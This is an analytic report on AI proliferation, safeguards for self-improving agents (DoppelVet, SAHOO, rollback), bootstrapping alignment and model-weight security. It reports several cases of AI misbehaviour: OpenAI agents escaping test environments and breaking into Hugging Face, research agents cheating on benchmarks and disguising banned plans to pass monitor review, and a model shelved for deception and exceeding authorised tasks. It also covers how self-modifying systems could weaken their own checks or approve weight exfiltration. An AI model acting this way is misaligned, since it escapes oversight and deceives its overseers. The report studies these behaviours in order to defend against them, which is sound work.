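The time it takes open models to match closed ones roughly measures how fast all this happens together. AISI put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025. The lower figure comes from standard benchmarks, and the higher one from METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. AISI suggests that some developers may tune their models more heavily for the standard benchmarks, in which case the lower figure would understate the gap in real ability.

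Leading closed models were similarly close to each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale. The top 10 were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that gap corresponds to a lead of about four months.

Training on another model's outputs, often called distillation, can reduce the cost of catching up. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples and trained a small version of LLaMA on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, could follow instructions and cost less than $600 to produce. It mostly acquired a style of answering and remained far weaker than the leading models, but the project showed that developers may be able to cheaply reproduce behaviour that another developer spent heavily to create.

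Even perfect protection of a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because an imitator only needs enough of the model's answers to train a student model. Distillation also doesn't reliably transfer the original model's safeguards. A student trained on the original's best programming work won't necessarily learn its refusals, and may pick up traits that nobody noticed in the data.

### How quickly could a small actor catch up?

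To turn benchmark scores into a rate of progress, Ho and colleagues use a simple relation between a model's capability *C* and its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*k* measures how much capability improves with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models. Among frontier models, *b* rises by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

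Imagine an actor with a hundredth of the leader's training compute. If its algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year, it reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where

*g*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln *g*

At sixfold a year, this takes about 2.6 years. If recursive self-improvement doubled the pace, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, a factor of 36, and it would take about 1.3 years.

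Estimates of the current rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of threefold a year, while Barnett collects estimates as high as 60-fold. Ho and colleagues get about ninefold when they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years for the smaller actor to reach the leader's present level |
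|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 |
| 36-fold | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

Better hardware would shorten these times a little. If a fixed budget also buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, the wait at a sixfold yearly gain falls from 2.6 years to about 2.2.

The example's main weakness is that it gives the small actor the same improvements as everyone else. Researchers may need large computers to discover these improvements. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate of improvement may depend on how much compute a developer uses, though they lacked the data to test this. A method that saves much of the compute in a very large training run may save little in a small one. If the leader gains sixfold a year and the small actor only threefold, the small actor needs more than four years to reach the leader's present level, and the leader pulls further ahead throughout.

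Distillation and theft can instead shorten the delay. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because those models benefit from compute spent on the models they learn from. An actor that can train on the leader's outputs may catch up sooner than the formula predicts, and one that steals the weights doesn't have to wait.

The leader also keeps improving, so if both actors gain sixfold a year and neither buys more chips, the hundredfold difference remains and the smaller one stays 2.6 years behind. This gap is about 0.77 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly less than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

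Whether a constant lead makes anyone safer depends on the danger. If the leader's customers use its newer models to find and repair software flaws, an attacker with a weaker model may achieve little. But a model that can provide the missing knowledge for a biological weapon can still do so after better models exist. For this kind of danger, the years in the table are the time available to prepare, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer.

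Recursive self-improvement can extend a leader's advantage as well as shorten the time others take to reach the same abilities. Suppose only the leader can use it, and gains 36-fold a year while the smaller actor gains sixfold. The original hundredfold gap grows to 600-fold after a year. Rediscovering the leader's latest abilities would then take much longer, but a single successful theft of its weights could end a long period without proliferation and would transfer a much larger advantage.

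### How one leak can lead to others

Suppose each developer of a dangerous system has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6%. With 10 it is 18%, and with 30 it is 45%. The real numbers could be worse, since a new developer that stole its system may have weaker security than the company it stole from, or may want to resell it.

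Agreements also become more complicated as the number of developers grows. If each developer has to be confident that every other is keeping its promises, three developers need three pairwise arrangements, 10 need 45, and 30 need 435. An international inspector could reduce the number of arrangements but would still have to find all the developers. They are easier to find when each needs an enormous data centre than when a few GPUs can run a stolen model.

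Competition adds pressure to skip checks. With a lead of about four months, a developer could pause for two eight-week evaluations before an equally fast rival caught up. If a leak removed the lead, even one evaluation would put the developer behind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn of a potential race to the bottom on safety under such pressure.

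A leak can pressure the leader to hurry and skip checks, which makes another leak more likely. The amount of pressure depends on who receives the leaked system. A criminal group with 300 agents may add to the danger without threatening the leader's business, while a well-funded competitor could make the leader hurry even if the competitor's own security is excellent.

The loop could also end if a leak caused visible harm and persuaded companies and governments to strengthen security. OpenAI tightened its test environments after the July attack, though its agents escaped again in September.

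### The case for wider access

Proliferation can make people safer when it helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is a recent example. The attackers' model was closed and unreleased, while the company had to fall back on an open Chinese model because, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, the safety filters on commercial American models could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out.

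*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in The Citizen's *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals*. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in broad access, but the filters did hinder a real investigation.

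OpenAI responded partly by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations greater access. Such programmes can help defenders without releasing the weights. They work less well for an organisation that had not been approved before an attack, and the company that owns the model still decides who gets access.

A separate concern is that a company or government with sole control of rapidly improving AI could become too powerful for anyone else to resist. Wider access reduces that risk, spreads the economic benefits and lets independent researchers look for faults. AISI recognises that openness helps competition and scrutiny, but warns that users can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it does not control.

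These arguments support deliberate access much more than theft. When someone steals a model, hospitals and software maintainers gain nothing, and the thief may keep the theft secret for as long as possible. A self-proliferating agent may not serve anyone. A developer can therefore favour sharing its models widely and still have good reason to prevent leaks.

How deliberately releasing a model affects security depends partly on how quickly defenders can use its capabilities. A model that finds software flaws helps maintainers patch them, sometimes within days. A model that helps design a pathogen may also help design a vaccine, but people still have to manufacture and distribute it. Releasing the same model could therefore improve security against hacking while making a biological attack harder to stop.

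A developer can release a restricted model later but cannot take back published weights, which is a reason for caution. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies as reversible. That influence may be harder to reverse if it comes from being the only company with a rapidly improving system, since that advantage could become permanent.

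Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the benefits of proliferation and are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. For systems past the second threshold, they recommend caution until someone has shown that society can withstand catastrophic attacks. This puts the burden of proof on those who want wider access. It also requires an agreed test of resilience. Without one, a company could keep its advantage indefinitely by saying that society was not ready.

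To help settle the disagreement, researchers could give a small team an open model capable of AI research and a fixed computing budget, then measure how much the team improved the model's performance on harmless tasks over several months. If progress soon levelled off, a leaked system would be much like any other stolen software, and the case for sharing would be stronger. If the model kept improving with little help, even a leak that seemed minor could become catastrophic.

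## How could guarantees be kept through upgrades?

Developers cannot patch copies that have left their control, so they have to catch a bad upgrade before it spreads. Six measures can help, listed here in roughly the order they would apply: limits on what an upgrade may change, records of where its parts came from, tests of properties that must not get worse, approval by something the upgrade cannot alter, staged release, and rollback that also removes inherited flaws. All six are familiar from ordinary software engineering. Controlled experiments give some support to the tests, but the case for using the other measures on self-improving systems relies more on argument than on experiments.

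### A proposed upgrade

This example shows what each measure does. Suppose a developer's coding agents work on temporary machines. After each task, a program deletes the machine and builds a new one, which takes four minutes. One agent proposes keeping the machine and emptying only the working folder, which takes five seconds. The proposal consists of a new clean-up script, a note in the agents' shared memory that recommends it, and a shorter test suite that leaves out a slow test.

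The script has a flaw that neither the developer nor the agent has noticed. Some programs save login tokens in a hidden folder elsewhere on the machine, so an agent doing the next task there could find a token and log in to a service it has no right to use.

### Limits on what may change

A system can raise its score by weakening its own checks. To prevent this, Gong and colleagues suggest limiting which components it may modify. A coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit security tests or widen its own permissions. In the three-part example upgrade, agents may write scripts and notes but may not change the test suite, so the system rejects the shorter suite and passes the other two parts on.

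Such limits work only if the agent cannot get around them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some practical evidence. In that study, AI agents searched for training methods that make small models behave better, and the operating system, rather than instructions, kept one set of test data out of their reach. The agents did try to get around other rules. Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, including 10 whose training data imitated a benchmark's format. None of those 10 reached the top three on that benchmark's leaderboard.

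The developer also has to protect every component that a guarantee depends on. The separation between tasks depends on the clean-up script, for example, but that script is on the permitted list. Model weights are even harder to protect this way, because a training run can change a model's behaviour on tasks unlike those in its data. It can weaken the model's refusals, and the developer can't block that with a rule like the one that stops an agent from editing a file.

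### Records of where things came from

A developer who discovers a contaminated benchmark or skill needs to know what else the contamination has affected. Gong and colleagues propose linking every accepted upgrade to its source, test results, whoever approved it, any change in permissions, and everything later built on it.

In the example, the record shows that the agent adapted the script from a public code repository and then used it successfully in 40 tasks, each on a freshly built machine. Those successes don't show how the script would behave on a machine that several tasks share. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that local success is evidence that an upgrade is useful, but is not permission to use it more widely.

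A record also has to match the software that is running. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes rolling back one version of an agent because an intended change to its prompt had not taken effect correctly. Testing the intended prompt would not have shown how the agent in use behaved.

Records that agents write about their own work need checking too. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. In eight of the 39 flagged cases, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan so that it would pass review.

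Even an accurate record shows only where a flaw could have spread. Two successors with the same flaw may have inherited it from a common parent or each learned it from the same bad benchmark. The developer has to test them to find out which. Rewriting also makes a flaw harder to trace, for instance when an agent condenses 50 notes into one rule and drops the sources.

### Tests of what must not get worse

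Because proofs cover only narrow properties, most claims about an upgrade have to rest on tests. The basic measurement that Gong and colleagues recommend is a difference in risk,

Δ*r* = *r*(new version) − *r*(old version)

with the same evaluator and the same environment for both versions. A positive value means that the measured risk has gone up.

The developer should calculate this separately for each property, because an average can hide a loss in one of them. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues combined benchmark results using a geometric mean. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero.

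The developer should also compare each version with a fixed early version, as with certified products. If each version were compared only with the one before it, 20 upgrades could each lower the rate of correct refusals by one percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. All 20 could pass, and the rate would have fallen by 20 points.

Two upgrades can also get identical test results and still differ in safety. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two candidate programs get there with the same score in the same number of steps, but only one leaves the sushi alone. A check based only on the score and the number of steps will pass both programs or fail both, wherever its pass mark is set.

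Their method, DoppelVet, adds a comparison before the system adopts an upgrade:

1. It searches for an alternative upgrade that gets exactly the same test results as the candidate but behaves as differently as possible.
2. It runs both from the same starting state.
3. A language model judges whether the candidate is riskier than the alternative. It does so twice, with the order reversed, because such judges can favour whichever option they see first or last.
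4. The system accepts the candidate, rejects it, or abstains and stays as it was.

Duan and colleagues measured how often a harmful upgrade got a higher risk score than a harmless one. Across nine judge models, DoppelVet raised the average from 76% to 94% in the simulated worlds and from 68% to 83% for customer-service agents. In tests with ten rounds of self-modification in the simulated worlds, it reduced the share of runs that had a loss of safety at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%.

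If the risk were equal and independent in every round, it would have dropped from about 3.6% per upgrade to about 0.04%. That would just meet the 0.05% limit calculated earlier for keeping a guarantee through 100 upgrades with 95% confidence. However, the six environments were small and fully predictable, and the weaker result for customer service is probably a better guide to real agents. Duan and colleagues also point out that judging one upgrade safer than another does not certify either as safe.

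In the example, the old and new clean-up methods pass all the same tests. DoppelVet might expose the flaw by comparing the script with one that also empties the hidden folder. But if none of the test tasks involves logging in, no token is left behind, both scripts leave the machine in the same state, and DoppelVet misses the flaw.

### Approval the candidate cannot alter

Good test results are of little use if the candidate system controls how they are interpreted. Gong and colleagues therefore separate the power to propose an upgrade from the power to approve it. They want the strictest separation for changes to the evaluator or the improvement mechanism, which must be approved by an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.

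Chen and colleagues built a simple version of this. Approval applied to one exact piece of code, any edit cancelled it, and a separate evaluator scored only approved methods. This stops an agent from getting a harmless draft approved and then swapping in something else, but it does not improve the approver's judgement. Their monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the two may have shared blind spots. Other AI reviewers have read a plainly insecure instruction and approved it.

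The example's approval service runs on machines that the agents cannot reach. A person must approve anything that affects the separation between tasks, under the developer's rules. The reviewer sees that all 40 recorded tasks used fresh machines, so they allow only a trial without access to live servers.

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a much larger upgrade when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

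The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a finished, valuable model because of safety tests. It is weaker evidence of how reliable the process is, because OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, and a single refusal doesn't show how many bad upgrades have passed. A company also has a commercial interest in approving its own models, which is one argument for legally requiring audits.

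Shelving a release is also narrower than rejecting an upgrade, because the company can still use the model internally or reuse its training data and methods. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If that model inherited anything from GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected users only to the extent that OpenAI had found and removed the cause of the earlier failures.

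### Staged release

Some flaws appear only in real use, so a developer can introduce an upgrade gradually. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends starting with a shadow system, which runs the upgrade on held-out cases without replacing the version in use. For new models, Shah and colleagues suggest first releasing a weaker version, such as one without tool access, then looking for misuse and checking the safeguards before the full release.

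The developer first tries the clean-up script on 500 tasks. If one task in 200 leaves a token that the next task opens, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. In this example, a monitor catches it on the second day. If it happened in only one task in 10,000, the same trial would have about a 5% chance of revealing it, and the developer would probably have then used the script everywhere.

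Staged release therefore relies on problems showing up early, on somebody watching for them, and on the first ones being small enough to survive. Shah and colleagues accept that observing harm and then responding is not enough when the harm could be severe. If someone copies the model weights during a trial, the trial has failed, even if it involved only a few machines. This is why it matters that the reviewer in the example made it a condition that the exposed tokens do not open any live server.

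A small trial is also less informative about a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Tests are harder to detect when they use real tasks instead of artificial ones, which favours staging, but only if the trial looks like ordinary work.

### Rollback that removes inherited flaws

The developer restores the old clean-up program. By then, the agent has written two new skills that call the script, the note recommending it is still in shared memory, and records of the 500 tasks are in the training data for the next model. Restoring one file removes none of these. Further upgrades may not remove them either, since agents in earlier experiments kept insecure habits after a clean benchmark replaced a poisoned one.

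The developer can use the records to trace the two skills, disable them, and test them again with the old program. It can also delete the note and the affected training data and cancel the exposed tokens, none of which a software change would do. If training on that data has already begun, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the data was added or test the resulting model for the flaw. More safety training may not be enough, since Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which hidden harmful behaviour survived it.

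They also outline a way to test whether recovery works. Researchers save a baseline, introduce a known flaw, and let the system build on it. They then remove the flaw's original source without resetting the system, measure the remaining harm, and carry out the repair. Finally, they let self-improvement resume and check whether the flaw returns. This last stage matters in the example because agents still gain from faster clean-up and may invent the same shortcut again. The developer should add a test that runs two tasks in a row on one machine, with a login in the first.

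Duan and colleagues include rollback in their system. If monitoring finds a violation, the system returns to the last validated state and repeats its checks before continuing. None of the protected runs in their simulated worlds ended with a loss of safety. But Pu and colleagues note that there is little evidence on what happens when self-improvement resumes after a repair, and a software rollback cannot undo physical effects. If a faulty controller starts a chain of failures in a power grid, for example, restoring the old controller will not by itself bring the power back.

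### SAHOO: measuring drift in each cycle

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of test with rules for when to stop. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, revise its answers to programming, mathematics and factual questions for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, SAHOO measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, checks whether it has broken any stated rules, and estimates how likely it is to lose earlier gains.

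The first measure is the goal drift index. It compares the current answer with the original one in four respects: meaning, vocabulary, format, and the statistical pattern of recent answers. The index is a weighted sum,

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × pattern + 0.21 × format + 0.12 × vocabulary

If the four measurements are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the index is about 0.33. The process stops when the index passes 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues derived the weights and this threshold from a small set of calibration tasks, in which people had labelled the answers that showed substantial drift.

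The next component, constraint-preserving loss, is described in the paper as something simpler than the training penalty its name suggests. SAHOO lists any broken rules in the prompt for the next cycle and asks the model to fix them. If an answer satisfies none of the rules, the process stops.

The regression-risk estimate concerns the quality score. SAHOO fits a straight line to past scores to predict the next one, and assumes that the prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that the next score falls more than δ below the best so far is then

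*R* = Φ((*Q*_best − δ − *Q*_predicted) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of past scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a best score of 0.80, a predicted score of 0.78, a tolerance δ of 0.05 and σ of 0.03, the risk is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

Across 189 tasks, the quality score rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average drift index was between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke rules 170 times, all in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of these violations were fabrications.

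These results do not show how much SAHOO contributed, because the researchers did not run the same tasks without it. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer. Each cycle changes the prompt and not the weights, so the experiment is closer to repeatedly correcting an answer than to making a series of lasting upgrades.

A more basic weakness for security is that the index measures the size of a change, not its importance. Changing one word in a program can turn off certificate checking. If that change shifts the four measurements by only 0.01 or 0.02, the index is below 0.02, far under the threshold. A security repair that rewrites the program might score much higher.

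### Whether SAHOO's guarantees survive upgrades

The regression-risk bounds that Sahoo and colleagues describe as formal guarantees of safety apply to quality scores, so a system could keep its score and lose a security property without violating them. Sahoo and colleagues also assume that changes in quality are independent and follow the same normal distribution in every cycle. An upgrade can break both assumptions, because successors inherit flaws from their predecessors and a new improvement mechanism may produce larger or more erratic changes than the old one.

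A separate bound limits drift. It assumes that drift changes in any cycle by at most a constant *L* times the change in quality, so drift must stay the same if the quality score does. The DoppelVet experiments include many upgrades that produce equal scores through different behaviour, and this sort of assumption would fail for them.

The derivation also contains a mistake. It adds up the sizes of the quality changes, which are never negative and so cannot cancel, but then treats gains and losses as cancelling. This leads to the conclusion that drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles when quality is not improving on average. Without the cancellation, the bound grows in direct proportion to the number of cycles.

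Sahoo and colleagues also show that, in a simplified model, average drift settles at *L*μ / (1 − *L*) if *L* is below one, where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle. With a gain of 0.01, drift settles at 0.01 if *L* is 0.5 and at 0.09 if *L* is 0.9. If *L* reaches one, drift never settles. But *L* describes how the current system responds to improvement, and an upgrade could change *L*.

The threshold has a similar problem, since the paper states that it must be recalibrated for new kinds of task or model. The paper also states that a system designed to evade the detector might succeed. After each upgrade, a developer would have to recognise whether the system had changed enough to require recalibration and, if it had, collect new human labels. SAHOO is better understood as a check that can stop some bad runs early than as a guarantee that carries over to successors.

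### Bootstrapping

All these measures take expert work, and faster upgrades require more of it. One answer is to let each trusted generation of AI help secure the next, which Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call bootstrapping. They expect that automated researchers may eventually replace human ones, and that already aligned AI systems could then align their successors better than people would.

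The process has to start with an aligned model. Containment might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it would not make the model try its best at alignment research, and sabotage of novel research could be hard to detect. Shah and colleagues also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI capabilities will not jump far in one step if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Their approach can tolerate surprises that are rare, moderate and limited to a few abilities. The assumption does not limit how quickly the steps follow one another.

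For a guarantee to last, the risk per upgrade must keep shrinking. Bootstrapping could in principle achieve this, but only if AI gets better at checking its successors faster than they get harder to check.

### Evidence that AI can align AI

The study by Chen and colleagues is the most direct evidence in favour. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

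Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures on which the researchers proposed something, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. The comparison favored the agents, though, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results.

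In these experiments a strong model improved much weaker ones, which is the reverse of bootstrapping. In a smaller test that came closer to bootstrapping, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

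So a model can usefully help align a somewhat stronger one, at least when people have already decided what to measure. The score covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real successor might well undergo. They also warn that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that those that appear only over days of work will take much longer to study. In those cases, alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

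### Judging safety research

Someone also has to decide which safety research is worth doing and whether to believe it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while people would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

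With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The original 60% was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results do not prove that models have become worse. But bootstrapping requires this kind of judgement to improve along with general ability, and the results give no sign that it does. Humans also scored well below 100%, so disagreeing with the labels is not always a mistake.

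*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why poor judgement could be dangerous even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. It considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to estimate the chance that the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. The estimate depends on questions without clear right answers, such as how far a test result applies outside the test. People are often wrong about such questions, so agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

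Science usually corrects its errors through repeated trials, but an error in assessing an AI could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. If the company then uses that system to assess its successor, the mistake also affects the next decision. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that each assessment should also estimate whether people will be able to check the new agent's research.

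A large amount of evidence may help less than it seems to. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a misaligned successor 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But suppose AI agents designed all three tests, and a shared blind spot makes them fail together in 5% of cases. Each test still misses 10% overall, but the chance that all three miss is now about 5%, or 50 times as high. Adding a test without the blind spot could bring that chance below 5%, but adding more tests from the same agents could not.

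## How can model weights and research methods be kept from leaking?

Approval checks, staged releases and rollbacks don't work on a stolen copy of a model, so developers also have to keep the model weights from leaking. They have to protect the training code, the training data and what researchers know about building the next version too, because a thief could use any of these.

### Why research methods are harder to guard than weights

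Weights are large and sit on known machines, so a company can in principle track every copy. Training code and data are also files, but they are more spread out because researchers and AI agents use them every day. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". This kind of knowledge can exist in many forms at once. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief could copy the code, steal the document or get someone to talk.

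Many valuable insights are also small. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately. A stolen research method has to be used in training first, but it may improve every model the thief trains from then on. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that wants to protect its methods has to protect its weights.

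Security measures can't stop rivals from discovering a method independently. Suppose 10 rival laboratories are working on the same problem and each has a 5% chance per month of finding the method. The chance that none of them finds it in a given month is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the secret lasts about two and a half months on average. If AI doubles each rival's monthly chance to 10%, the average falls to about a month and a half, which makes very costly protection for a single method harder to justify.

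### RAND's five security levels

Most of this work uses the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five levels of security by the attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
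| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Each level refers to the kind of attacker a company can stop, so a company can drop a level without changing its defenses if AI gives criminal groups skills that only states had in 2024.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for insights. To protect an insight, a company first needs a suitable level of security for its weights and then further measures. The two levels can differ. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

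For insights, levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. Level 3 adds formal rules on who may see what, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and separation between parts of the network. Levels 4 and 5 would change how people work, with rooms shielded to block stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

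### Progress towards the higher levels

The SL5 Task Force (2026), a non-profit group, published the first draft of a standard for level 5 in March and updated it in June. The aim is for a laboratory to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes longest, such as constructing buildings and buying suitable hardware. More than 50 people are contributing, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

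Government standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July 2026, is a first draft of US guidance. The agenda for a workshop that month lists presentations on both the level 5 standard and a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). Ordinary data-centre rules don't fully cover AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that monitoring methods from office networks may not cope with the volume of data inside an AI cluster, and that operators hesitate to isolate a suspicious machine because lost computing time is so expensive.

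Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a RAND level for its current defences in its main security statements of 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says the company cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covers since May 2025. RAND's level 3 includes disloyal insiders, so Anthropic's standard does not cover everything at that level.

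Anthropic has tested stricter security on a small scale. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, including work towards running them disconnected from outside networks. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had a prototype and a list of the controls it would need, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity. The team did not build the matching physical protections, so the prototype provides little evidence of how the whole arrangement would withstand a state attacker.

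OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It restricted network and tool access for its Astra model and strengthened the encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes training models in environments without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That is much faster than the half hour staff had in August to rule out a false alarm, but it doesn't include the time before the order is given.

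### Fewer people and systems with access

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of being bribed, blackmailed or hacked, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one within a year is 63%. With 10, it is just under 10%. If any access also needs approval from a second person in the group of 10, the attacker has to compromise two of them, and the chance drops to about 0.4%.

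The last figure assumes that the two approvers' errors are independent, but an attacker who fools one with a convincing request may fool the other with the same request.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to restrict access to its model weights. Staff would need a stated reason, a hardware key and another employee's approval to get temporary access. Researchers' tools would let them run experiments without touching the weights directly. The company also planned to set out fake weights as bait, since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder.

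Restricting access to insights is harder because research depends on sharing them. Anthropic planned to divide its training techniques into compartments, so that compromising one account would expose only some of them. AI research agents with insider-level access complicate this, because an agent may be more useful if it can draw on every team's results, but anyone who compromises it could then get all of those results.

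### Encryption while the model is running

Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and on the network. But a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the memory encrypted and decrypting data only inside a protected area of the processor. A key server releases the decryption key only after checking a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software running on the machine.

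The processor then becomes a root of trust, and today's AI chips are not fully trustworthy in that role at level 5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on a separate general-purpose processor. Commercial designs are not built to withstand an attacker with physical access. An approved program might also leak data through a series of individually permitted steps.

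Whenever the software that runs the model changes, someone has to tell the key server to trust the new version. If an improvement mechanism can grant that approval itself, it can also approve a version that copies the weights out, and the encryption won't prevent the leak even if it works as designed.

### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of model weights helps defenders, because a limit on outgoing data can make stealing them very slow. If a model takes up one terabyte and the cluster can send out only one gigabyte a day, sending out a complete copy would take 1,000 days.

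| Daily limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Time if the thief compresses it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 250 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 25 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 2.5 days |

A limit like this gives defenders time to catch a theft even when detection is slow. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. In that time, a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would get 0.8% of an uncompressed model, which is useless by itself.

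Frequent upgrades can also help. If the company replaces the model every 100 days and deletes the old weights, a thief who needs 250 days to copy them never finishes. But this works only if the new weights differ throughout. If the upgrade is a small addition to unchanged weights, as in low-rank adaptation, the thief can keep everything copied so far and has only the addition left to copy on top of the original weights, which may take one extra day.

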